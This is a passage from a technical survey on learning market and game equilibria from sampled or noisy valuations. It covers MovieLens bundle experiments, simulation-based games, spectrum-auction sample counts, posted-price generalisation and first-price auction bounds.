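Much of this success is due to the budgets. When each unit-demand buyer pays their whole budget for one film, any two sold films together cost more than 10, and nobody has more than 6. With 50 buyers and 30 films, the learner could give the 30 richest buyers one film each at random, without looking at any data. Any bundle that a buyer could afford and would prefer would then contain only one film. If each film is included in a bundle independently with probability one half, fewer than one bundle in 30 million has only one film. Viswanathan and colleagues note that with nearly equal budgets, any assignment of one film per buyer at these prices is consistent with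 samples of two or more films, provided every film is sold.

The loss is a more meaningful test with 30 buyers and 50 films, because 20 films are left over and cost nothing. A buyer can then be tempted by a bundle if it contains at most one of the 30 sold films. This holds for 35% of three-film bundles, 8% of five-film bundles and 0.05% of ten-film bundles. Direct learning had a much lower loss than indirect learning here when bundles were small and there were few samples, but indirect learning had the lower loss in most other cases.

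### Which method gave unit-demand buyers more

With 50 buyers and 30 films, direct learning gave buyers more total value than indirect learning in almost every setting once it had enough samples. With few samples it did worse, because it gave the first few buyers large bundles that were certain to contain their best available film, which left no films for the rest. Indirect learning gave each buyer one film, even when the choice was a guess.

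Direct learning sometimes delivered more total value than the best equilibrium. In samples of ten films, a buyer's nine least favourite films are never the best in the bundle, so the data don't show how much the buyer likes them. When only such films remain for a rich buyer, direct learning moves on to poorer buyers until it finds one for whom a remaining film is the best in some sample. That buyer usually values the film more than the richer buyer does, which raises the total, but the richer buyer may envy them.

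With 40 buyers and 40 films, the same caution made direct learning perform worse than indirect learning. The best plan gives each buyer one film, but direct learning gives a buyer nothing if it cannot identify a suitable film. Indirect learning gives that buyer an arbitrary leftover film, which is usually still worth something. The gap was widest for large bundles, where each sample reveals little about any single film.

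With 30 buyers and 50 films, both methods reached the value of the best equilibrium, though direct learning reached it slightly sooner for some bundle sizes. When either of two films could be a buyer's favourite, direct learning gives the buyer both, since there are enough films.

### Burned films and bundle size

For additive buyers, Viswanathan and colleagues had no algorithm for computing equilibria with indivisible goods. They instead compared direct learning with a method that estimates each film's value by regression and then computes an equilibrium as if buyers could own fractions of a film. With many samples, direct learning reached more than 60% of the value of this method. The comparison favours the fractional method, because buyers cannot use part of a screening, but it does not show how close direct learning came to the best equilibrium with whole films.

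As the number of samples grew, the total value first fell and then rose again, while the number of burned films rose and then fell. Suppose each sample has three films and Ann has bought films 1, 2 and 3. A sample of films 3, 4 and 5 then costs only as much as film 3, about a third of her budget, so other buyers can afford it. If one of them prefers it to their own bundle, the learner burns film 4 or 5.

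With five samples, few such overlaps occur, and most films go unsold and end up for free with the richest buyer, who values all of them if additive. With a moderate number of samples, there are many overlaps but not enough separate bundles to sell every film, so the learner burns many. With thousands of samples, the learner can find many bundles that do not overlap and sell most of the films. A sample then tends to contain only sold films and costs more. Viswanathan and colleagues offer this explanation of the pattern, which the mirrored curves support, but did not test it separately.

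The submodular results were similar, with two differences. The total value was low when there were few samples, because a buyer who can use only three films gains little from many free ones. Larger bundles also reduced the total sharply. In the version where buyers gain nothing after three films, samples of ten films gave only about a quarter of the value that samples of three gave. A drop of about this size is expected, because thirty films make ten separate bundles of three but only three separate bundles of ten. Since each buyer can use only three films, the small bundles provide 30 useful films and the large ones provide 9.

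### What ratings and simulated bundles leave out

MovieLens users rated only single films. The experiment calculates each bundle's value from these ratings, using the same type of valuation that the algorithm assumes, so it cannot show whether real buyers fit that type or what happens if they do not. Someone might enjoy a film less after seeing a similar one the same day, or want a sequel only together with the original.

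The sampled bundles were also more varied than real ones would be. Every film was equally likely to appear, and no two films tended to appear together. A shop that sells the same few packages every day produces samples much closer to the worst case, in which the algorithms cannot tell goods apart. Testing this would require records of the bundles a seller actually offers.

Ratings are also a poor substitute for the prices people would pay. MovieLens users rate films from memory, while a buyer decides whether something is worth the money before having it. The website also influences what users rate. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined 4.2 million ratings from 2015 to 2018 and found that 49% of users entered all their ratings within a single day. New users first choose from a small pool of mostly well-known films, and their early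 ratings determine which films the site shows them next.

The average user in these data rated 170 of more than 36,000 films. To build a market of 50 buyers and 30 films, a researcher must therefore choose films that many people have rated or fill in missing values, and Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain which they did. The choice affects the comparison between the methods. If most of the chosen films are popular, almost any film is worth a good deal to any buyer, so indirect learning loses little by guessing values. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that guessing worked well because values differed so little.

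The rating scale is also a problem for totals, because a five-star film need not be worth five times as much to someone as a one-star film. GroupLens' *MovieLens Datasets*, a short history by the lab that runs the site, reports that users gave a surprisingly steady mix of ratings over 17 years, even after the site introduced half-stars in 2003. That steadiness doesn't show that stars are proportional to value. The ranking of films determines what a unit-demand buyer would choose, but total value depends on the numbers, and so does the bundle an additive buyer prefers.

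The simulated buyers also reported their values exactly, and a film's value stayed the same across samples. The small random amounts that broke ties were part of the true values, not reporting errors. The experiment therefore did not test how sensitive the unit-demand algorithm is to small reporting errors.

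## Equilibria from noisy valuations, 2019 to 2023

The algorithms in the previous two sections learn from the exact values of bundles drawn from a distribution, and an error of a penny can invalidate their guarantees. A group centred on Brown University studied learners that can query the value of any bundle but receive only noisy answers. Such a learner can repeat a query and average the answers, and because it chooses the queries, its guarantee can cover every bundle. The group first developed the method for games and then adapted it to quasi-linear markets.

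### Games that only a simulator can describe

A normal-form game has a set of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every strategy profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. A player's regret at a profile is the most they could gain by switching strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. At a Nash equilibrium every player's regret is zero, and at an ε-Nash equilibrium it is at most ε.

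For many games, nobody can write the payoffs down. Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, study games in which the analyst knows the players and strategies but can find payoffs only by running a simulator, whose results vary at random. The relevant payoffs are the averages over this randomness. Researchers have used simulators to analyse advertising auctions, energy markets and the video game StarCraft.

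Small errors in the payoffs can add or remove exact equilibria, so analysts use approximate ones. Suppose the estimated game is a uniform ε-approximation of the real one, meaning that every player's payoff at every strategy profile differs by at most ε between the two. If s is an equilibrium of the estimated game and a player's switch would lead to profile t, the player's estimated payoff is no higher at t than at s. The real payoff may be up to ε higher than estimated at t and up to ε lower at s, so the player gains at most 2ε by switching, and s is a 2ε-equilibrium of the real game. By the same argument with the games swapped, every equilibrium of the real game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated one. Both results also hold for mixed strategies, in which players randomise, because a mixed profile's payoff is a weighted average of ordinary payoffs, so its error is also at most ε.

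For example, suppose two advertisers each choose one of three bidding programs. The game has nine profiles (pairs of choices) and 18 payoffs, each between −$10 and $10 in any single simulation run. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, about 5,300 runs of each profile put all 18 estimates within $0.50 of their true averages with probability 0.95. In that case, neither advertiser could gain more than $1 on average by switching programs at an equilibrium of the estimated game. The simulator may use the same random web visitors for all nine profiles, since the bound requires independence only between runs.

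The group's longer paper, *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), adds a bound based on Rademacher averages, which measure how strongly the sampled payoffs correlate with random plus and minus signs. This bound does not explicitly depend on the number of payoffs and is tighter when payoffs rise and fall together. But its constants are larger than those in Hoeffding's bound, and with δ = 0.1 it can be tighter than Hoeffding's only in games with more than 50 million payoffs.

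Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, sample in rounds to reduce the number of samples needed. After each round the algorithm stops sampling any strategy that is clearly worse than another whatever the other players do, since no equilibrium uses it. They tested this on congestion games, in which players choose facilities and their payoffs depend on how many others use the same ones. With five facilities the algorithm needed 46% fewer samples than sampling everything equally and had a smaller error. With two facilities it needed more than twice as many samples as equal sampling, because there were few strategies to drop.

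All of this requires a finite list of payoffs. *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti, 2020) allows infinitely many strategies by assuming that the payoffs come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at different points are correlated.

### From games to markets

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2021), in *Learning Competitive Equilibria in Noisy Combinatorial Markets*, replace payoffs with values for bundles. They consider buyers who cannot calculate their own values exactly, such as a company that estimates the value of a set of radio licences with a heuristic, or with an exact program that it stops early. Each estimate is a random number between 0 and c, and the buyer's valuation v(S) is the average estimate for bundle S.

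Their definition of equilibrium allows the Lindahl prices of Lahaie and Parkes's auction, so it also requires that no other assignment would earn the seller more at the same prices. When each good has its own price, this condition means that unsold goods have a price of zero. In an ε-equilibrium, each buyer's surplus may be up to ε below the best available, but the seller's condition must still hold exactly.

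Now suppose that the estimated valuation v̂ is within ε of the true one for every buyer and every bundle, and take an equilibrium for the estimates in which a buyer gets bundle A. For any other bundle T,

v(A) − p(A) ≥ v̂(A) − p(A) − ε ≥ v̂(T) − p(T) − ε ≥ v(T) − p(T) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one uses the equilibrium. The seller's condition involves only prices, so it carries over unchanged. The outcome is therefore a 2ε-equilibrium for the real buyers. By the same argument, an α-equilibrium of either market is an (α + 2ε)-equilibrium of the other. So the 2ε-equilibria of the estimated market include every real equilibrium, and all of them are 4ε-equilibria of the real market.

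The factor of 2 is unavoidable. If two goods have the same price and the learner estimates both at 5 when one is worth 4 and the other 6, each estimate is off by 1, but the buyer may get the good worth 4 and lose 2.

The total value of the outcome is also within 2εn of the best possible. This follows from adding up the inequality over all n buyers and using the fact that no other assignment earns the seller more. The learned outcomes in budget markets had no comparable guarantee unless the algorithm secured one separately. The first part of the argument still works in budget markets, because errors in the values do not affect which bundles a buyer can afford. If v̂(T) ≤ v̂(A) for every affordable T, where A is the buyer's own bundle, then no affordable bundle is worth over 2ε more to the buyer than A.

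### How many answers the learner needs

The simplest algorithm asks each buyer about each bundle t times and averages the answers. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of t independent answers, each between 0 and c, misses its mean by ε or more with probability at most

2 · e^(−2tε²/c²).

There are n · 2^k buyer–bundle pairs, so the chance that at least one average misses is at most n · 2^k times this number. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for t gives

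t = (c²/(2ε²)) · (k ln 2 + ln(2n/δ)).

If buyers care about only some of the goods, the number of pairs N is smaller, and the second factor becomes ln(2N/δ).

One market in the experiments has one buyer interested in 12 licences and six buyers interested in six each, which gives 2^12 + 6 · 2^6 = 4,480 pairs. Answers in this market range up to 402. With ε = 1.25 and δ = 0.1, the first factor is 402²/(2 · 1.25²) = 51,713 and the second is ln(2 · 4,480/0.1) = 11.40, so the learner needs about 590,000 answers per pair. The total for all pairs is 2.64 billion, which matches the 2,642 million that Areyan Viqueira and colleagues report.

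The number of answers per pair grows only in proportion to k, so they describe the method as statistically efficient. But the number of pairs doubles with each added good. If all seven buyers were interested in all 18 licences, the answers per pair would rise only from 590,000 to about 900,000. There would be 1.8 million pairs, however, and the total number of answers would exceed 1.6 trillion.

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes data complexity, the number of random conditions the learner must draw, from query complexity, the number of times it must compute a payoff under some condition. Suppose the uncertainty in the licence market is about future demand for mobile data, so that one demand forecast gives one value for every pair. If each forecast requires costly market research,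 the number that matters is the 590,000 forecasts. If forecasts are easy to get but valuing a bundle takes an hour of computing, it is the 2.64 billion valuations.

Averaging repeated answers removes only random error. If a buyer's planning software always omits a cost, the learner will precisely estimate the wrong value. The answers must also be independent, but a person asked the same question twice will probably repeat the first answer. The model therefore suits buyers whose values come from a randomised computation better than buyers who rely on their own judgement.

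### Dropping bundles that cannot matter

The second algorithm in the 2021 market paper estimates some values more precisely than others. It first queries every pair and estimates all the values to within some error ε̂. It then drops the pairs it can rule out and queries the rest many more times.

The rule for dropping a pair rests on the first welfare theorem. Every equilibrium of a quasi-linear market maximises total value, so if no value-maximising assignment gives bundle S to buyer i, no equilibrium does either. To test a pair, the algorithm adds buyer i's estimated value for S to the highest estimated total that the other buyers could get from the remaining goods. It drops the pair if

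(estimated value of S to i) + (best estimated total for the others) + 2ε̂n < (best estimated total overall).

The margin of 2ε̂n allows for two errors. An assignment gives out n bundles, so its true total may be up to ε̂n above its estimate, and the best assignment's true total may be up to ε̂n below its estimate.

The two rooms from the start of the report illustrate the rule. Ann values the large room at 6 and the small one at 4, Ben values them at 5 and 1, and each wants only one room. Suppose the estimates are exact, but the learner knows only that they are within 0.4 of the true values. The best total is 9, with Ann in the small room and Ben in the large one, and the margin is 2 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. If Ann gets the large room, the best total is 6 + 1 = 7. Adding the margin gives 8.6, which is still below 9, so the learner drops the pair of Ann and the large room. Of the eight pairs, only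 Ann with the small room and Ben with the large room are left, because every other pair falls short by at least as much.

The rule does not work in budget markets, where an equilibrium need not maximise total value. In the budget version of this example, Ann gets the large room in every equilibrium that fills both rooms, but the rule would have dropped that pair.

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues state that dropping buyer-bundle pairs preserves the guarantee, with ε now meaning the small error on the remaining pairs. This is not true in general. A bundle that a buyer cannot receive in any equilibrium may still limit the prices, because at those prices the buyer must not prefer it to the bundle they do receive.

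Suppose that in the first round the learner estimates Ann's value for the large room at 5.6 instead of 6, with the same estimate for both rooms together. It still drops these pairs, and later rounds reduce the error on the remaining two to 0.01. Under these estimates, pricing the large room at 1.6 and the small one at 0 gives an equilibrium, since Ann's estimated surplus is 4 from either room. Her true surplus from the large room is 6 − 1.6 = 4.4, so she loses 0.4 by staying in the small one, while the claimed guarantee allows a loss of only 0.02.

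The original argument still holds if it uses the largest error on any pair, including the dropped ones. A learner can also recover the stronger guarantee by setting each dropped bundle to the highest value its error allows before computing prices. In the example, that value is 5.6 + 0.4 = 6. If the resulting equilibrium gives no buyer a dropped bundle, nobody loses more than twice the final error.

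A similar problem arose in research on games. One version of the group's algorithm looks only for equilibria without randomisation, and it stops estimating a player's payoff at a profile once the player's regret there is clearly positive. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a counterexample to its guarantee. A player has two strategies with true payoffs of 2 and 1. After a rough first round, the algorithm estimates the second at 1.45 and stops sampling it. The next round estimates the first at 1.8, with an error of at most 0.2. The second strategy now appears only 0.35 worse than the first, so it counts as an approximate equilibrium at the tolerance of 0.4, although it is actually 1 worse and the claimed limit is 0.8.

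Mishra and colleagues proved that exact equilibria of the estimated game remain safe. This result has limited use, because the estimated game may have no exact equilibrium without randomisation, and finding one can be computationally intractable. They therefore require a larger regret before dropping a payoff, by a margin that depends on how approximate an equilibrium the analyst intends to compute. Another version also covers mixed equilibria, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

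### The spectrum-auction simulations

Areyan Viqueira and colleagues first tested their market algorithms on unit-demand buyers, with 5 to 20 buyers and as many goods, values of up to 10, and a learner that asked only about single goods. For a target error of 0.05, the theory allows a buyer to lose up to 0.1 by not getting their best bundle. The largest loss to any buyer averaged about 0.002 across the simulated markets. At this target, dropping pairs reduced the number of answers needed by more than 30% in every setting. The reduction was larger with more goods and usually smaller with more buyers, because the margin in the rule grows with their number. At a target of 0.2, dropping pairs sometimes took more answers than the simple algorithm to reach the same accuracy.

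They then used two published models of spectrum auctions in which licences for neighbouring areas are worth more together. Both have 18 licences and one national buyer, with six regional buyers in the global synergy model and five in the local synergy model. An average bundle is worth about 80 to a buyer, and the noise in each answer was a random number between −1 and 1. The table gives the total number of answers in millions.

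| Target ε | Global model, simple algorithm | Global model, dropping pairs | Error on remaining pairs | Local model, simple algorithm | Local model, dropping pairs | Error on remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2,642 | 720 | 0.73 | 330,497 | 270,754 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 660 | 226 | 1.57 | 82,624 | 73,733 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 165 | 117 | 3.41 | 20,656 | 22,054 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 41 | 69 | 7.36 | 5,164 | 7,580 | 7.27 |

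At the finest target in the global model, the second algorithm used 27% as many answers as the simple one. Its first round, which asks a quarter as many questions about each pair as the simple algorithm does, took 660 million answers, and the later rounds took only 60 million more. A pair that survives to the end takes about two million answers after the first round, so on average at most about 29 of the 4,480 pairs can have survived.

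The margin 2ε̂n removes the saving at coarse targets. With seven buyers and a target of 1.25, the error after the first round is about 2.6 and the margin about 37. With a target of 10, the margin is almost 300, which is most of what even the highest bundle value in the model could make up. The algorithm then drops few pairs at first and needs more answers for the extra rounds. The raw totals slightly understate its performance because it finishes with a smaller error on the remaining pairs. To reach an error of 7.36 in the global model, the simple algorithm would need about 76 million answers, compared with 69 million for the algorithm that drops pairs.

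Because of the gap in the proof, the smaller errors in the table do not bound buyers' losses. In the first row for the global model, an error of 0.73 suggests a loss of at most about 1.5, but the first-round error on the dropped pairs supports only a looser bound of about 5.3. The measured loss, which covers all bundles, was 0.0022.

Testing a pair means solving an assignment problem, which took about 20 seconds in the local model. That model has hundreds of thousands of pairs, because the national buyer wants all 18 licences and so has 2^18 = 262,144 bundles. The algorithm therefore started with a quick overestimate of what the other buyers could get, giving each their favourite bundle that avoids S, even if these bundles overlap. The overestimate can make the learner keep a pair unnecessarily but never drop one it should keep. The exact test then covered only 180 pairs in the first round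 and fewer in each later one. This limit helps to explain why the saving was only 18% at the finest target.

Prices were a bigger problem than noise in the local model. All 40 simulated markets in the global model had an equilibrium with a price for each good, but only 18 of the 50 in the local model did. For the other 32, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues chose the prices closest to an equilibrium, and the worst-off buyer lost about 12 regardless of the target error. More answers cannot reduce this loss, which would remain even if the learner knew every value exactly. Lindahl prices would remove it, but the experiments used only prices for single goods, which are simpler for bidders.

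### Bounds that take account of how noisy the answers are

The noise in these simulations never exceeded 1, so one answer per pair is already within the target error of 1.25. The simple algorithm required 590,000 answers per pair because Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of possible answers, so it must hold even for a buyer who answers 0 half the time and 402 the other half.

Bennett's inequality also uses the variance σ² of the answers. In the form that Cousins and colleagues give, it guarantees an error of at most ε on all N payoffs, or here all N pairs, from

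2 ln(2N/δ) · (c/(3ε) + σ²/ε²)

answers for each. Answers spread evenly between 1 below and 1 above the true value have a variance of 1/3. For the global model this gives about 2,450 answers per pair, less than half a percent of Hoeffding's number. Only about five of these are due to the variance. The remainder guards against rare extreme answers, which the learner cannot rule out when all it knows is that answers lie between 0 and 402.

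A learner will not normally know the variance, but it can estimate it from the same answers. This raises the bound to about 19,000 answers per pair, or about 85 million over 4,480 pairs, compared with 720 million for the algorithm that drops pairs. This method doesn't require solving any assignment problems, and its guarantee covers every bundle, so it also covers the prices.

The 2020 paper on games also used a bound of this kind, but based it on the largest variance anywhere in the game, so a single noisy payoff increased the number of samples needed for all the others. Cousins and colleagues give every payoff its own bound. Their algorithm samples in rounds of growing size and stops sampling a payoff once its estimate is within ε. In simulated games with 80 strategies per player, this saved many samples when most payoffs had little noise, and few when most had close to the maximum noise.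 Apart from logarithmic factors and the term for extreme answers, no method with the same uniform guarantee could use fewer samples.

The two ways of stopping early can work together, since one stops sampling payoffs that are already estimated well enough and the other stops sampling those that cannot affect the equilibria. Mishra and colleagues combined them for games, using the corrected rule, and in some cases needed half as many samples as Cousins and colleagues' algorithm to find equilibria of similar quality.

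## Auctions and prices computed from a sample of buyers, 2016 onwards

In the markets described so far, the buyers stay the same and the learner lacks information about their valuations. Shops and auction sites, by contrast, may know a good deal about past customers but often face new ones. Researchers model this by treating each buyer, or each group of bidders in an auction, as a random draw from an unknown population. A seller can then use past buyers' valuations to set prices for new buyers, and an analyst can use them to work out how people should bid against rivals whose valuations they do not know.

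### Ties at equilibrium prices

Equilibrium prices may fail to coordinate buyers even when the seller knows every valuation. In a quasi-linear market for two rooms, suppose Ann values the large room at 6 and the small one at 4, and Ben values them at 5 and 1. The lowest equilibrium prices are 2 for the large room and 0 for the small one. At these prices Ben prefers the large room, while Ann gets a surplus of 4 from either. In equilibrium she gets the small room, but she could just as well choose the large one, which Ben also wants.

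Hsu, Morgenstern, Rogers, Roth and Vohra analyse this problem in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*. They define the over-demand for a good as the number of buyers who have it in at least one of their favourite bundles, minus the number of copies on sale, or zero if that is negative. The over-demand for the large room is 1. They focus on the lowest equilibrium prices because many natural ways of adjusting prices lead to them, and these prices always leave some buyer indifferent.

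Over-demand can be much larger. Suppose there are n buyers and n goods, and buyer i values goods i and n at 1 and everything else at 0. The lowest equilibrium prices are all zero. In equilibrium buyer i gets good i, but every buyer would be just as happy with good n, so its over-demand is n − 1. If buyers choose between their two favourites by flipping a coin, about half of them choose good n. Hsu and colleagues prove that no tie-breaking rule avoids this problem if buyers apply it without knowing each other's valuations.

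Such large over-demand requires exact coincidences among the values. A market with unit-demand buyers is generic if no selection of the buyers' values can be added and subtracted to give zero. The market with two rooms is not generic because 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, but tiny random changes to the values would almost surely make it so. In a generic market, over-demand at the lowest equilibrium prices is at most 1 for every good, however many copies there are, so at most 101 students would choose a course with 100 places. Hsu and colleagues extend the result to valuations built from matroids.

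A seller who knows the valuations can sometimes set prices that avoid ties. If the large room costs 3 instead of 2, Ann strictly prefers the small room and Ben the large one. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such robust prices to exist and an algorithm that finds them.

### Learning what new buyers will demand

A seller can compute equilibrium prices for n sampled buyers and post them for n new buyers from the same population. Because the prices depend on the sample, a guarantee for the new buyers has to hold for all possible prices at once.

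Hsu and colleagues therefore treat demand at posted prices as a class of functions. Each list of k prices gives one function, which maps a buyer's valuation to the bundle the buyer would choose. The valuation is the input and the prices are the unknowns, the reverse of the earlier work on learning from purchases.

A buyer chooses the bundle with the highest surplus, v(S) − p(S), which is linear in the prices. The same structure made purchases by linear buyers easy to learn, and the same theorem applies. If some prices explain the choices of a group of buyers, k + 1 of those buyers and their choices are enough to reconstruct a function that explains the whole group's choices. Predicting a new buyer's bundle therefore takes at most about k/ε sampled buyers, leaving out logarithms, as it did for linear buyers.

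This does not yet guarantee accuracy for all prices at once. When a function can give many different answers, as it can here with 2^k bundles, a class may be learnable even though some of its functions have misleading averages on the sample. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider each good separately and predict only whether the buyer takes it. Learning these yes-or-no answers is no harder than learning to predict the whole bundle, so about k/ε samples are enough. Because the VC dimension sets a minimum number of samples for learning a yes-or-no class, the VC dimension here is at most of order k. A small VC dimension guarantees accuracy for all functions in the class at once.

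The dimension cannot be smaller than k in general. Suppose one of the k goods is a sofa, and k − 1 buyers each value the sofa at 1 and have a different favourite among the other goods, worth 2 to them. Each of them chooses the sofa if it costs less than 1 and their favourite costs over 1 more than the sofa. The seller sets each favourite's price separately, so can get any subset of these buyers to choose the sofa. One last buyer wants only the sofa, values it at ½, and buys it if its price is below ½ but not if its price is between ½ and 1. Prices can therefore make any subset of the k buyers choose the sofa, so the k buyers are shattered.

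The resulting guarantee depends on the number of copies, s, of a good. If at most s + 1 of the sampled buyers take the good, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of new buyers who take it exceeds s by at most on the order of

√(k · s · ln(1/δ)) + k ln(1/δ).

The excess is at most a share ε of the supply once s is at least on the order of k ln(1/δ)/ε². For ten goods, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,000 copies of each good, times an unspecified constant. This requirement does not depend on the number of buyers. The theorem suits concert tickets or course places better than houses, because with only one copy of each good the possible excess is many times the supply.

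### Pseudo-dimension and total value

The seller may also want to know how much value the new buyers will get. Each list of prices gives a function from a buyer's valuation to the value of the bundle they choose. The VC dimension does not apply to these functions because their outputs are numerical, so Hsu and colleagues use the pseudo-dimension. A set of inputs is shattered if each input can be assigned a threshold so that functions in the class go above and below the thresholds in every combination. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. For yes-or-no functions it equals the VC dimension. Unlike the fat-shattering dimension from the work on purchases, it does not require the functions to clear the thresholds by a margin.

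If the outputs lie between 0 and H and the pseudo-dimension is d, then the average of every function in the class is within ε of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples of order

(H²/ε²)(d ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

To bound the pseudo-dimension, Hsu and colleagues count how many patterns of purchases m buyers can show as the prices vary. The choices of k + 1 buyers determine the whole pattern, and each of them can choose any of 2^k bundles. The number of patterns is therefore at most the number of ways to pick k + 1 buyers out of m, times 2^(k(k+1)). Shattering m buyers takes 2^m patterns, so m cannot be much larger than k². Unit-demand buyers each choose one of only k goods, which lowers the bound to about k, ignoring logarithms. The number of samples needed for total value therefore grows quadratically with the number of goods, or almost linearly if buyers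 are unit-demand. For over-demand, it grows linearly.

The final theorem on total value is much weaker than these dimensions suggest. It guarantees that the old prices give new buyers at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible total, provided that the best total for the sampled buyers is at least on the order of H³ · √n · k⁴/ε², ignoring logarithms. If no bundle is worth more than 1 to anyone, n buyers can have a total value of at most n, so the condition can hold only if n is at least on the order of k⁸/ε⁴. For ten goods and ε = 0.1, k⁸/ε⁴ is a trillion. The proof may be loose, since nothing in the paper suggests that so many buyers are necessary.

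Neither learning result assumes anything about the class of valuations, but the learner needs the complete valuation of every sampled buyer. Suitable prices must also exist for the sampled buyers, and Hsu and colleagues prove small over-demand only for unit-demand and matroid-based valuations.

### First-price auctions and Bayes–Nash equilibrium

Unlike buyers facing posted prices, bidders in a first-price auction need to think about each other. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so someone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning. Bidders therefore shade their bids below their values, and the right amount of shading depends on what they expect their rivals to bid.

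Values are private if each bidder knows their own value and only the probability distribution of the others' values. A strategy is a rule that turns a bidder's value into a bid. Strategies, one per bidder, form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no bidder could raise their expected surplus by bidding differently, whatever their value. In an ε-equilibrium, a bidder could gain at most ε by doing so.

In the standard example, Ann and Ben have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose Ben always bids half his value. His bid is then below b with probability 2b, for any b up to ½. If Ann has value v and bids b, her expected surplus is

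2b(v − b),

which is largest at b = v/2. So it is best for Ann to bid half her value too, and the same argument applies to Ben. With a value of 0.8, Ann bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and has an expected surplus of 0.32.

The calculation requires the distribution of Ben's values, which a real auctioneer or bidder rarely knows. Fu and Lin (2020), in *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions*, replace it with m samples, each containing one value for every bidder. They have in mind data from market research, surveys or simulations. Past bids would be easier to collect, but inferring values from them requires assuming that the past bidders were in equilibrium. Bidders who return for later auctions might also distort their bids to influence what the analyst learns.

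### Estimating surplus for every monotone strategy at once

When the rivals' strategies are fixed, the learner can estimate a bidder's expected surplus by applying those strategies to the sampled values and averaging the results. This takes only on the order of 1/ε² samples, because the bidder's expected surplus depends on the rivals' bids only through the distribution of the highest one. Searching for an equilibrium is harder because it compares many strategies on the same samples, and the estimates have to be accurate for all of them.

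No finite number of samples makes that possible for arbitrary strategies. Suppose Ann has value 1 and bids ½, and Ben's value is uniform between 0 and 1. Whatever the samples are, Ben's strategy might be to bid 0 at exactly the sampled values and 1 at all others. Ann then always wins on the samples, with a surplus of ½, but wins with probability 0 in the real auction.

Fu and Lin therefore consider only monotone strategies, in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid. This restriction doesn't hurt the bidders, because against any given rivals, every strategy has a monotone alternative that does at least as well for every value the bidder might have.

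With two bidders, the proof that monotone strategies are learnable is short. Ben's value is sampled m times, and Ann, whose value is v, bids b. Ben's bids rise with his value, so Ann wins on the j lowest samples, for some j between 0 and m, and loses on the rest. Her surplus is v − b on each sample she wins and 0 on each she loses. Each sample has a fixed threshold to compare her surplus with. For a given j, comparing v − b with the thresholds on the samples she wins gives at most j + 1 patterns of above and below. On the samples she loses, the pattern is always the same because her surplus is 0.

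There are m + 1 choices of j and at most m + 1 patterns for each, so there are at most (m + 1)² patterns in total. Shattering m samples requires 2^m patterns. Six samples would require 64 patterns, but at most 49 are possible, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 5, however complicated the distribution and the strategies are.

With n bidders, each rival has their own cut-off in the list of their sampled values, and the number of patterns grows to about m^(3n). The pseudo-dimension is then at most on the order of n ln n. If values lie between 0 and H, the number of samples that makes every estimate accurate to within ε is of order

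(H²/ε²)(n ln n · ln(H/ε) + ln(n/δ)),

or about n/ε² if H is 1, leaving out logarithms. The same bound holds for the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids and which serves as a model of crowdsourcing contests.

The dependence on n and ε is nearly the best possible. Fu and Lin construct auctions in which each of n − 1 bidders has a value that behaves like a slightly unfair coin, whose bias shrinks as the number of bidders grows. A learner who could estimate the surplus from every monotone strategy could tell which way each coin leans, and this takes many samples when the bias is small. They conclude that some distributions require more than n/(4 × 10⁸ · ε²) samples, for ε below 1/4,000 and δ below 1/20. Because of the constant, the bound is useful only for showing how the required number of samples grows with n and 1/ε. For ten bidders and ε = 1/5,000, it is less than one sample.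 The bound also applies only to estimating the surplus from all monotone strategies, and a learner who wants just one approximate equilibrium might need fewer samples.

### From sampled values to equilibria

Computing an equilibrium as if the m sampled profiles were the whole population gives bidders too much information. If Ann's m sampled values are all different, she can infer from her value which profile she is in, and therefore Ben's exact value. She would then bid just above him, which she could not do in the real auction, where their values are independent.

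Fu and Lin instead draw each bidder's value separately from that bidder's own m sampled values. To show that the estimates remain accurate, they consider shuffling each bidder's column of samples at random. When the real values are independent, the shuffled profiles are just as likely as the originals, so the sample bound applies to them too. Averaging over all possible shuffles gives exactly the expected surplus when values are drawn separately. The error increases from ε to 2ε and the chance of failure from δ to Hδ/ε, but the change in the chance of failure affects the number of samples only through a logarithm.

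By the same argument as for games with estimated payoffs, any monotone ε′-equilibrium of the auction with these artificial values is an (ε′ + 2ε)-equilibrium of the real auction. The reverse is also true, so the learner does not miss any equilibrium.

The method also covers some markets in which bidders must pay to learn their values, such as by inspecting a house. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and the house is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to the buyer. The expected benefit of inspecting equals its cost at a threshold price r, where ½(10 − r) = 1, so r = 8. In a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it, buyers can wait for a low enough price before they inspect. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that equilibria of this auction correspond to equilibria of a first-price auction with transformed values. Fu and Lin prove that about n/ε² samples suffice to find an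 approximate equilibrium of the Dutch auction whose total value, after inspection costs, is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum, minus ε.

### Computing the equilibrium

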